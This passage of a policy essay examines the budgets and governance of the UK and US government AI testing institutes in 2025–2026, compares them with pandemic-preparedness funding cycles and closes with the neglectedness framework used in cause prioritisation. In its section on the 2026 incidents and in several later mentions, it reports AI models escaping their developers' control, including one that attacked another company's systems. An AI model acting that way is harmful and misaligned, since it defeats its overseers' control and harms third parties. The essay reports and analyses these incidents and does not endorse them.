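Congress has not settled the 2027 figure. The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the administration requested, but would keep the manufacturing centres and some local projects. *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026) puts NIST's total under the bill at around $1 billion, a cut of $160 million. Gates and Szakal put it at $1.3 billion. Both are correct, because McKenzie leaves out the projects chosen by members. The Senate bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

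These totals don't show what the centre would get. It receives $10 million of a laboratory budget of more than $700 million, so it could double in size or disappear without noticeably changing NIST's total. The detailed instructions that accompany a spending bill usually set its funding. The Senate committee released its report on 12 November 2026, six weeks after the fiscal year had begun (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

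Agencies have been running on another continuing resolution. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, it expires on 11 December, and negotiators had not agreed on funding levels by late November. Until Congress passes a full budget, the centre probably can't begin the expansion the White House asked for.

A separate bill would give the centre a stronger legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsored the bill with support from both parties, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. This is twice what the centre receives but less than the administration's request for 2027.

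Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the $20 million to $100 million, arguing that the centre would have too many duties for the lower sum. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the committee, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment. Obernolte also withdrew, for a similar reason, a second amendment that would have lifted a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

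The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of opposition to the centre. Republicans and Democrats on the committee both wanted to spend more, and they put off the argument about how much. The bill's connection to a broader framework may be a more serious obstacle. Obernolte is also working on that framework, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and it would combine legal status for the centre with limits on many state AI laws. Those limits are contentious, and if the centre's future depends on them, a much harder negotiation could hold up an uncontroversial proposal.

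Outside groups have lobbied for the centre too. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent House appropriators a letter signed by 26 organisations, including AI safety groups, universities, a software trade association and the software company Workday. The signatories asked Congress for more than the previous year's $55 million for NIST's AI work and $10 million for the centre, but did not name a sum. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also called for more money and support. Preparedness grants for health departments never had such wealthy backers. It is unclear whether AI companies would keep supporting the centre if its findings began to cost them money.

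### Names, directors and silence

Apart from its budget, the American centre has been much less stable. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left a few weeks later. The centre then avoided the layoffs that Axios reported it was facing.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was to reach voluntary agreements with developers and test for demonstrable risks, such as AI helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It was also to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems and oppose burdensome regulation of American companies by other governments.

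The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the name, kept the work on weapons and cyberattacks, and moved away from bias and other social harms. The American change was bigger because the centre was also given the job of promoting its country's industry. An agency can promote an industry and still test its models honestly, and developers may cooperate more readily with an agency that wants them to succeed. But the two aims conflict when an American model does badly in a test, because a frank report might help a foreign competitor.

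In 2026 the centre had trouble with leadership and publication. The main account is ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. In April the Commerce Department hired a director for the centre and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, presumably Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University whom the Senate confirmed in May, has also been the centre's acting director. Counting Kelly, the centre has lost at least three directors in less than two years, and an unknown number of other staff have left.

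The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations. It had released several, including joint reports with the UK institute in late 2024 on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and later reports on Chinese models. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped. In the same budget cycle, the administration asked Congress for $5 million for research that included publishing such evaluations.

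The centre may still be testing models and passing its results to developers, intelligence agencies or the White House, even if it has stopped publishing them. Some findings about weapons or cyberattacks ought to stay secret. But without published results, outsiders can't judge whether the tests are thorough or whether companies act on them. Unpublished reports are also of little value to other researchers and to governments that can't afford an institute. The centre could have the same budget as in 2025 but contribute much less to public knowledge.

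Sometime between late July and early November 2026, the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as the name for the whole technology, so the new title probably reflects his vocabulary rather than a decision to study systems far beyond human ability. Obernolte's bill would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

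The most disputed change is who supervises the centre. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally part of the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said instead that the president had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers.

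Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, even on cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, said that such institutions should have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others see the change as a promotion, because an obscure unit with $10 million a year might get more attention and money if it were closer to the president, who has otherwise taken a hands-off approach to AI safety.

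These views are compatible, because one is mostly about independence and the other about resources. The White House could give the centre $28 million and also decide which of its results the public sees. The centre had stopped publishing by August, and the former officials described the reporting arrangement as recent in November, so the arrangement may not be why it stopped. Both could instead result from an earlier decision to control the centre's work more closely. With only two anonymous sources and no public explanation, it is too early to tell whether this is the case. An informal arrangement would at least be easy for a later administration to undo.

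According to ABC News, the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. That matches the £60 million (about $80 million) in DSIT's plan. If the extra £120 million is spread over three years, the British budget will be about thirteen times the American one. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, which would be spending less on its public testing body than many of those companies spend on a few dozen engineers.

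### Other governments

Most other institutes are smaller than Britain's, and some have no separate budget. The table lists the funding governments announced at or near each institute's launch.

| Body | Start | Money announced | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Part of its host's budget | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | €46.5 million for setting up | European Commission |
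| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | S$50 million for its host, from 2022 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Federal industry department |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Part of its host's budget | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | About ₹205 million for a wider programme on trustworthy AI | Network of universities and other partners |
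| French institute (INESIA) | January 2025 | Existing agencies' resources | Network of state bodies |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | 2026 | A$29.9 million | Federal industry department |

These amounts are poor guides to each government's annual spending on the safety of advanced AI. The Canadian figure, the easiest to interpret, averages C$10 million a year (about $7 million at the exchange rate of the time), somewhat less than the American centre gets. Singapore's S$50 million went to a centre that worked on privacy and trust in digital technology before the government also made it an AI safety institute. India's sum covers a wider programme that includes the institute and research projects on subjects such as bias and deepfakes.

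Unlike the institutes, the EU AI Office has a legal duty to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. If its budget shrank, it would still have to supervise developers, though perhaps less well. It also promotes the use of AI in Europe, so only some of its staff work on the dangers of the most advanced systems.

Japan's government has announced the most ambitious staffing plan. In December 2025 it said it would first double its institute's small staff and then aim for about 200 people, to match Britain. Like the British plan of the same year, this was a target that could change before anyone is hired.

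Like Britain and the United States, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped the word "safety". Nine countries and the EU had formed the network in 2024, and in late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore kept the word in their own institutes' names, and Australia used it for a new one. An institute's name is evidently a weak guide to what it does or how long its funding will last.

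Launch figures also can't show whether funding later fell. An announcement of C$50 million over five years records what a government intended to spend when interest was high, much as donors' first pledges to the Pandemic Fund did. Checking whether the money lasted would require several years of actual spending figures for each institute, and most of these institutes have existed for less than three years.

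### The incidents of 2026

In the second half of 2026, public concern about AI rose sharply after several security incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of one of its models, which had attacked another company's computer systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, from October, reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in incidents during testing in the preceding months, and that these had put pressure on governments to act. Funding decisions that came after the incidents were not necessarily reactions to them.

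| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Congress passes the 2026 budget, with up to $10 million for the US centre |
| April | The White House asks for an increase to $27 million or $28 million; a new director of the centre loses the job within days |
| 25 June | The House Science Committee approves $20 million a year, and Obernolte withdraws the $100 million amendment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the loss of control and the attack |
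| 22 July | Kratsios supports more resources for the centre, and Obernolte says it will need close to $100 million a year |
| August | Members of Congress ask why the centre has stopped publishing |
| September | After further reports of AI systems escaping control, Trump asks companies to police themselves under a voluntary agreement |
| 24 October | Britain announces £120 million more for its institute and £165 million for AI biosecurity |
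| 8 November | The Associated Press reports the informal arrangement with the White House |
| 12 November | The Senate committee releases its report on NIST's 2027 budget |

The main American proposals to spend more came before the July disclosure. The White House made its request in April, and Obernolte proposed $100 million almost four weeks before the disclosure. The day after the disclosure, Obernolte said it underlined the urgency of the centre's work, but he was using it to support a figure he had already proposed. This fits Birkland's account of focusing events.

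Britain increased the institute's budget by half after the incidents, and the timing makes a connection plausible. A year earlier, ministers had planned to hold the budget at £60 million until 2030. The Treasury did not cite any particular incident in its announcement. It referred generally to cyber, biological and other threats that AI makes worse, and argued that businesses would adopt AI more readily if they felt protected. The same package funded chip design, training and British AI companies, so the motive was at least partly economic.

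In the United States, by contrast, the incidents had not changed the centre's funding by early December. The president's most visible response was to ask companies to police themselves, and the administration has not said how it will check whether they do. The centre's testing would be one obvious way, but for now the centre has no permanent director, publishes no evaluations and is still waiting for its 2027 budget.

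## How far the pandemic pattern fits AI safety

By late 2026 the UK institute's budget had dipped slightly and was about to grow, while the US centre's had stayed near $10 million a year since 2024. Preparedness budgets took several different paths after outbreaks, so AI safety budgets could resemble them in more than one way. Three hypotheses are worth separating:

- a cycle, in which funding surges after a shock and returns to about its old level within a few years, as American bird flu funding did in 2007
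- a rising floor, in which funding surges and then loses part of the increase, but settles well above where it started, as the state preparedness grants had by 2019
- no surge, in which funding never rises much and so has little to lose

The formula for the share of an increase that a programme keeps, which helped to classify the preparedness grants, depends on the starting level chosen. Neither institute existed before 2023. If the starting level is zero, the US centre has kept its entire increase, because Congress allowed it up to $10 million in both 2024 and 2026. A very small budget would then count as a success in durable funding. It is more useful to treat the institutes' early annual budgets as the baseline and measure what later shocks added to them.

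By that standard, the US centre has had no surge. It changed its name twice, lost at least three directors and stopped publishing evaluations while its budget hardly changed. The Biden and Trump administrations both asked Congress for large increases, and by early December 2026 Congress had provided neither. The UK institute is harder to classify. Ministers planned a 9 percent cash cut from April 2026, but before the plan's first year was over they announced more than enough money to reverse it. A small dip lasting less than a year isn't erosion, and it is too early to know how long the new money will last.

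### Is attention fading?

In Downs's issue-attention cycle, public concern falls first and funding follows. American concern about AI has not fallen much, if at all. Each year, the Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose 14 points in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed within two points of that level since (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

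Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports larger changes in views on whether AI does more harm than good. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) gives the share of Britons who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, so a fall in that figure means people have become warier. The table shows percentages, with dashes for years without a figure.

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
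|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults more concerned than excited about AI | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| US adults who think AI does more harm than good | – | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 | – | – | 30 | 27 | 36 | 47 |
| Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks | – | – | 46 | – | – | 38 |

The nine-point fall in Gallup's figure between 2023 and 2025 is the closest thing to fading attention in these polls. The US centre's budget didn't fall with it, or rise when the figure went back up in 2026. Ipsos has no figure for 2025, the year British ministers planned their cut, so a similar dip in Britain that year would not appear in its data.

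Pew ran its 2026 survey in June, before OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a model, so the high level of concern did not depend on the summer's incidents. It is less clear whether those incidents changed opinion. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Yet YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from the same month, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* both reported growing worry. Concern was therefore at least steady in late 2026 and probably rising, whereas it should fall in the neglect phase of a cycle.

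People can worry about something without wanting politicians to deal with it first. When Britain's national statistics office asked people in June about the important issues facing the country, they most often chose the cost of living (88 percent), the health service (78 percent) and the economy (70 percent) (ONS, 2026). A government that let the UK institute's budget shrink would probably lose few votes, just as politicians seldom lose votes by neglecting pandemic preparedness.

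Much of the concern is also about jobs, which the institutes do little to protect. Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73 percent in 2025. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that one in three British adults, and nearly half of those under 50, think AI could put their own job at risk. Growing concern about AI could therefore bring money for retraining or unemployment support but none for testing models. The institutes' work on weapons and cyberattacks does match another common worry. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm others, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

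### Shocks and party politics

Birkland's theory of focusing events predicts that soon after a sudden disaster, new money will go to proposals that advocates had already prepared. The British timing fits, since the Treasury announced its extra £120 million three months after OpenAI's disclosure. In the United States, Obernolte had a proposal ready, but the centre had received nothing extra by early December. Congress hadn't settled the rest of the 2027 budget either, so the delay is weak evidence about how legislators saw the incidents.

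Even an agreed increase might not reach the centre in full. The Stand Up for Science Foundation warns that the administration will be able to delay or redirect research agencies' money unless Congress puts stronger safeguards into its spending bills. The centre is especially exposed to this risk because its allocation sets only a maximum.

The UK institute's budget has roughly followed punctuated equilibrium. It jumped from nothing to tens of millions of pounds, changed little after that, and had a second large increase in October 2026. Three years of budgets aren't really enough to test the theory, though. Public opinion fits it better, since the Pew figures jumped once, in 2023, and moved very little afterwards.

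AI safety has not yet faced a close equivalent of the partisan backlash that followed COVID-19, but a divide between the parties is opening. The share of US liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A separate YouGov poll in September found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

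Politicians have not divided this way so far. A Republican White House asked for two and a half times the centre's budget, and the House Science Committee supported the centre unanimously. The change of administration in 2025 changed the centre's instructions but not its funding, although the centre came close to major cuts. If voters come to see AI safety as a liberal cause, a future Republican administration might find such cuts easier to make.

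### Voters, suspicion and temporary money

Several of the other mechanisms have had little opportunity to operate. No government has had to compensate large numbers of people for an AI disaster, so it is unknown whether voters would reward compensation more than prevention. In polls they favour prevention, much as they do for pandemics. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But support for rules isn't the same as support for spending, because companies would bear much of the cost of meeting the rules.

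It would also be hard to argue after the incidents of 2026 that testing is unnecessary because nothing has gone wrong, though it might have been easier in early 2025.

Suspicion of officials' motives has also appeared in AI safety, but Gailmard and Patty's model concerns misused money, whereas Lutnick's 2025 complaint was about censorship and regulation. His complaint helped change the centre's name and instructions but did not reduce its budget.

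Governments may also be leaving costs to one another. Britain spends far more on its institute than the United States does, and American officials can read what the UK institute publishes. But the White House asked for a larger budget. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, a statement for the Center for Data Innovation think tank, Bhatti argued that the UK institute had lost relevance because other countries were concentrating on adopting AI. Bhatti's case for moving away from safety was that other countries were doing less of it, which is the reverse of leaving the costs to them.

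Of the problems seen in pandemic funding, reliance on temporary money is the most likely to affect the UK institute. If the institute hires researchers with the extra £120 million, their jobs will probably depend on a later decision to renew that funding, as the jobs of many American disease investigators did.

### The case for the analogy

The analogy looks strongest when applied to politicians' attention rather than the public's. Sunak's government announced its taskforce within five months of ChatGPT's release, and Britain and the United States both launched institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. By February 2025 the political mood had changed. In *UK Rebrands AI Safety Institute to Focus on National Security Risks*, McKay mentioned the British institute's renaming alongside a remark by JD Vance, the US vice president, that "hand-wringing about safety" should not dictate the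 future of AI. Bhatti traced doubts about the UK institute's relevance to that month's AI summit in Paris. Four months later the government pledged, in its spending review, the funding that became the level budget. After the incidents of 2026, ministers allocated another £120 million.

This sequence of alarm, indifference and alarm looks like a panic-and-neglect cycle with short intervals. Ministers were responding to one another and to the companies they hoped to attract, which would explain why steady public concern did not protect the budget.

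The institutes are also very young compared with the time that preparedness funding took to decline, and an early budget can reveal little about later erosion. In 2005, three years after their peak, the state preparedness grants still had 90 percent of their increase, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that the anthrax letters had produced lasting funding. Fourteen years later the grants had 48 percent. If the UK institute's creation counts as a surge, the planned £60 million a year was 91 percent of its 2025/26 budget in cash terms. The similarity to the grants' 90 percent is a coincidence, and only the grants' figure is adjusted for inflation.

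But the timing has other explanations. A level budget isn't unusual during a tight spending review, even if other research bodies did better, and the ministers who renamed the institute had recently raised no objection to its continuing. The institute also lost very little money in the neglect phase of this supposed cycle, compared with the collapse of American bird flu funding in 2007.

### The case against it

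The end of an outbreak gives governments a reason to stop paying. When HHS cancelled pandemic-era grants in March 2025, it argued that the pandemic no longer existed. Governments could not plausibly say the same of AI. The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it worsened, and by November ABC News was describing mounting reports of out-of-control AI agents. If use and incidents both keep growing, each year will bring new reasons to fund testing.

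This is probably the most important difference between the two problems, but it protects attention to AI more than it protects any particular budget. The risk of another pandemic didn't end with COVID-19 either. A few quiet years could reduce interest in AI testing, especially if companies announced they had fixed the faults behind the incidents. Attention could also move from testing to regulation, liability or jobs.

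Presenting AI safety as a security issue might also win it steadier support. In the United States, funding for emergency vaccines and drugs, which many legislators regard as defence, held up better than funding for health departments. The British government presented its October package as protection against hostile threats, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, joined the chancellor in announcing it. The UK institute already works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, so parts of government that seldom lose budget arguments may defend its funding.

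The American evidence that security framing attracts funding is weaker. The centre has concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks since mid-2025 without receiving more money. The Senate Appropriations Committee justified its $1.1 billion for NIST as a way to keep the country at the forefront of fields such as AI and quantum computing, and its summary doesn't mention testing models for dangers. Legislators may value NIST mainly as a source of industrial strength. The White House does use the language of security in its request for 2027, so a large increase would support the claim that this framing helps.

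Companies have their own reasons to want government testing. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a good result from a public body helps a developer more than its own assurances do. A federal tester could also help companies argue against fifty different sets of state rules. Obernolte and Trahan's draft framework would combine federal testing with limits on state rules.

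Still, a company can want a federal testing body to exist without wanting it to be large or strict. OpenAI's call for more money had not changed the centre's budget by early December. Support from wealthy companies may make the centre less likely to close but do little to help it grow.

The two cases disagree more about what will sustain attention than about what has happened. Shocks do seem to lead to more funding in Britain, and changes in political mood have altered both institutes' instructions, so some causes of the pandemic pattern are not specific to disease and can affect the institutes too. But there is no sign that fading public concern has reduced either institute's budget, and that is the mechanism most people have in mind when they compare AI with pandemics.

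### Refocusing as erosion

Refocusing an institute erodes safety funding if the same money then pays for less of the work that led people to count it as safety funding. Moving a tenth of the staff to other tasks reduces that work about as much as cutting the budget by a tenth. Whether refocusing counts as erosion therefore depends on what someone wanted the institute to do.

Bhatti thought removing bias and disinformation from the UK institute's priorities was a small change, because the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons. Neither Bhatti nor McKay says how much the institute had spent on the dropped subjects. The change may have freed some staff to work on catastrophic risks. But it was a loss for people worried about deception, and the public seems to share their concern. In the ONS survey, 81 percent of adults mentioned difficulty telling whether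 information is fake as a negative effect of AI, compared with 63 percent who mentioned cybercrime.

Bhatti would have preferred to go much further and turn the body into an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using AI. That would have left almost no safety funding, even if the government had doubled the budget.

A new name doesn't erode an institute's work if the same work continues. Peter Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", as McKay reported, and its research on keeping control of advanced models mostly supports this. New tasks deserve more scrutiny than a new name. The team on criminal misuse may do valuable work, but if the institute paid for it from existing funds, it had to spend less on something else.

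The same problem is more serious at the US centre, which took on promoting American industry with a much smaller budget. Congress may give NIST still more to do. According to Roll Call, on the day the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill, it also approved others that would require NIST to run a voluntary programme for tracking AI flaws, test ways of documenting models and write guidelines on making federal data easier to use for training AI. Other parts of NIST might take on these tasks, but if the centre had to share them without a larger budget, it would have less time for testing.

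The clearest case of erosion at either institute is that the centre tests AI without publishing the results. ABC News compared AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards. The centre's unpublished tests may still help developers, but the public has lost most of the benefit it received from the same $10 million a year earlier.

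This loss doesn't follow the panic-and-neglect pattern. Members of Congress were asking about the missing reports in August 2026, soon after a major incident, when public concern was high. Fading attention can't explain why the centre stopped publishing, but a decision by officials, the loss of staff and directors, or greater secrecy about security work could.

### What budgets could show by 2030

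Budgets for about 2030 will be a better test because both countries will have held elections. Americans choose a new president in November 2028, and that president's administration will write its first budget request for fiscal year 2030. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029. The British budget for 2030/31 will best show what remains without the £120 million, because the 2029/30 budget will still include some of that money if the Treasury spreads it to the end of the current plan.

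Whether a budget has returned to its old level depends on inflation. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the UK institute will need about £73 million in 2030/31 to buy what £66 million bought in 2025/26, and the US centre will need about $11.3 million in 2030 to match its $10 million in 2024. The table uses those amounts as baselines. Its higher figures are rough thresholds, chosen from increases that governments and legislators have already proposed.

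| Hypothesis | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Reaches £90 million or more, then falls to about £73 million or less by 2030/31 | Reaches $20 million or more, then falls to about $11 million by 2030 |
| Rising floor | Reaches £90 million or more, loses part of the increase and settles well above £73 million | Reaches $20 million or more, loses part of the increase and settles well above $11 million |
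| No surge | Stays near £73 million because the new money arrives slowly or replaces other funding | Stays near $11 million or below it throughout |

These comparisons need figures for actual spending and several years without another major shock. If a serious incident in 2029 brings in more money, a high budget in 2030 could reflect a new surge rather than a lasting increase. Canada may provide an earlier test of what happens when temporary funding ends, because its five-year commitment of C$50 million, announced in 2024, should run out around 2029.

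A budget cut would be stronger evidence of neglect if the institute lost a larger share of its funding than its parent organisation did. If the UK institute's budget and its department's research budget both fell by 20 percent, general austerity would be enough to explain the cut. If the institute's budget fell by 20 percent while the rest of the department's research budget grew, that would suggest a cause specific to AI safety. The number of evaluations published each year would help show whether the government had lost interest or had moved the work out of public view.

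## What neglectedness measures, and over what period

For people comparing causes, how much a possible budget cut by 2030 matters depends on what neglectedness measures. Neglectedness is one of three factors in the usual method, along with importance (how much good solving the problem would do) and tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve).

### The three factors

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative version of the method, in which each factor is a ratio:

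- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the three ratios cancels the percentages and leaves good done ÷ extra dollars, which is the marginal value of money.

Suppose solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, or 10 units for each 1 percent solved, and a 1 percent increase in resources would solve 0.05 percent of it. If current spending is $50 million, an extra $1 million is a 2 percent increase and does 10 × 0.05 × 2 = 1 unit of good. If spending is only $10 million and the other assumptions are the same, the extra $1 million is a 10 percent increase and does 5 units.

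80,000 Hours turns the ratios into scores, where an increase of two points means ten times the value. A problem that receives $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that receives $10 million scores 8. These scores depend on how people define the problem, because a narrow definition leaves out a lot of spending. The definition therefore has to be the same for importance and neglectedness.

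### Logarithmic returns

The formula is true by definition, so it can't show how marginal value changes as spending grows. For that, people usually assume that returns are logarithmic. Let S be the resources going to a problem, in millions of dollars, and suppose that the total good done is k log S, using the natural logarithm. The constant k is larger for problems that are more important or easier to make progress on. The value of a small addition is the derivative:

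marginal value = k/S

An extra dollar does five times as much good when spending is $20 million as when it is $100 million. Every doubling of S adds the same amount, about 0.69k, whether from $10 million to $20 million or from $100 million to $200 million. The logarithm is convenient for the framework because it keeps tractability the same at every level of spending, so only neglectedness changes.

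Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a formula much like the three-factor one from a model of research. In the model, nobody knows how much work a problem needs. Suppose it might take anything from $1 million to $1 billion to solve, and every order of magnitude in between seems equally likely. If x and y are the lowest and highest plausible costs, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is:

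chance of success = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

In this example, each doubling of spending (z) raises the chance of success by about 10 percentage points, so the chance that one more dollar will bring success is proportional to 1/z.

Cotton-Barratt also considered fields that contain many separate problems. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the cheapest would spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten, for the same benefit each time. Returns diminish in roughly the same way if researchers choose the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost. If they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once, returns may diminish somewhat more slowly.

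The evidence for diminishing returns is better than the evidence for a logarithmic curve specifically. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, found support in data on drug approvals, the history of research and falling costs as industries gain experience. Scannell reports that new drug approvals in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, then rose modestly. Returns clearly diminished, but many other things changed over those sixty years, so the figures can't establish that the decline was logarithmic.

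The choice of measure matters too, because returns can diminish in percentage terms while increasing in absolute terms. A reply to comments on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* discusses a finding that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But chips now have about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds far more of them than before.

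### Objections

Marginal value may fall more slowly than k/S. A common alternative model makes it proportional to 1/S^η, where a higher η (eta) means that returns diminish faster and η = 1 is the logarithmic case. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, used an η of 0.375 in 2021 to model returns at the charity evaluator GiveWell. For its own grants, it assumed logarithmic returns by default. If η is 0.375, a fall in spending from $100 million to $20 million multiplies marginal value by about 1.8, compared with 5 under logarithmic returns.

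Returns can also increase at first. A laboratory that tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon needs specialists, secure computers and access to the models before it can run any tests, so half the budget may buy much less than half the results. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales, but thinks this is more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. Cotton-Barratt warned that the logarithmic approximation can be inaccurate near the beginning of a field, and governments have been testing advanced AI only since 2023.

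*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* gives a reason why increasing returns might persist among charities. A firm with increasing returns can expand, undercut its competitors and keep growing until its returns diminish. A charity can't grow this way unless donors notice that it has become more cost-effective and give it more. If returns are increasing, a funding cut could lower the value of an extra dollar instead of raising it, as is usually concluded, because an institute that has become too small to work properly may achieve less with that dollar than it would have before the cut.

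The essay's main objection is that a cause may receive little money because funding it does little good. If other funders are well informed and share a donor's values, they will move money to wherever it does the most good until an extra dollar does equal good in every cause they fund. The donor then can't use spending levels to choose among the funded causes, and the causes with no funding are probably worse. Real funders are less consistent, but they may still know things the donor doesn't. The objection is weaker when a government cuts a budget for political reasons, since the cut is little evidence about the quality of the work, and much stronger when a programme lost its money because it was failing.

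John Halstead, a researcher on cause prioritisation, has criticised the framework's separate estimate of neglectedness as unnecessary. On 80,000 Hours' definitions, anyone who can estimate all three factors already knows how much good an extra dollar does. Halstead prefers direct estimates of marginal value where they exist, partly because they don't depend on diminishing returns. For example, if distributing bednets saves a child's life for about $7,500, donors can compare this with other health spending without knowing how much the world spends on malaria.

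People rely on the framework most for problems where direct estimates are hardest to make. Most people could not say what $1,000 would achieve in AI safety, but they might have a rough idea of how much doubling the field would help. Even then, Oesterheld argues, marginal value is hard to infer from neglectedness, because returns follow curves of different scales and shapes. A budget of $100 million might pay for nearly all the good projects in one field but hardly any in another.

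### This year's money, past work and future money

S could be what people spend on a problem this year (the flow), everything they have spent so far (the stock), or everything they will have spent by some future date. 80,000 Hours scores annual spending, whereas Cotton-Barratt's z is the total invested so far. People who justify k/S with Cotton-Barratt's argument and then use an annual budget for S are substituting the flow for the stock.

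Suppose two fields each receive $50 million this year. One has grown by 5 percent a year for a very long time, so its total spending to date is about 21 times this year's, or $1.05 billion. The other has grown by 50 percent a year, so its total is about three times this year's, or $150 million. The faster-growing field is therefore seven times as neglected when measured by total spending, even though the two are equally neglected when measured by annual spending.

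Future resources matter because other people may do the same work later. Suppose a problem must be solved by 2036, and work is equally useful at any time before then. If others will have spent $1 billion on it by the deadline, the value of an extra $1 million today depends on that total, however little they have spent so far. Leaving out later spending makes long-term problems look more neglected than they are, especially when people count importance over a century and resources over a single year. 80,000 Hours has no general way of accounting for future effort, though it suggests considering where resources are heading.

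The value of work often depends on when it is done. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* discusses reasons both for waiting and for starting early. People understand a threat better as it gets closer, so they can usually aim research on a specific danger better if they wait. Other work, such as correcting a field's direction, training people or attracting more support, is worth more when done early. Some research also has several stages, each depending on the one before, so hiring more people later may not make up for a late start.

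Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If these guesses are even roughly right, we can't get S simply by adding up dollars from different years. A small cut that stops an institute from training its first researchers could do more harm than a larger cut ten years later.

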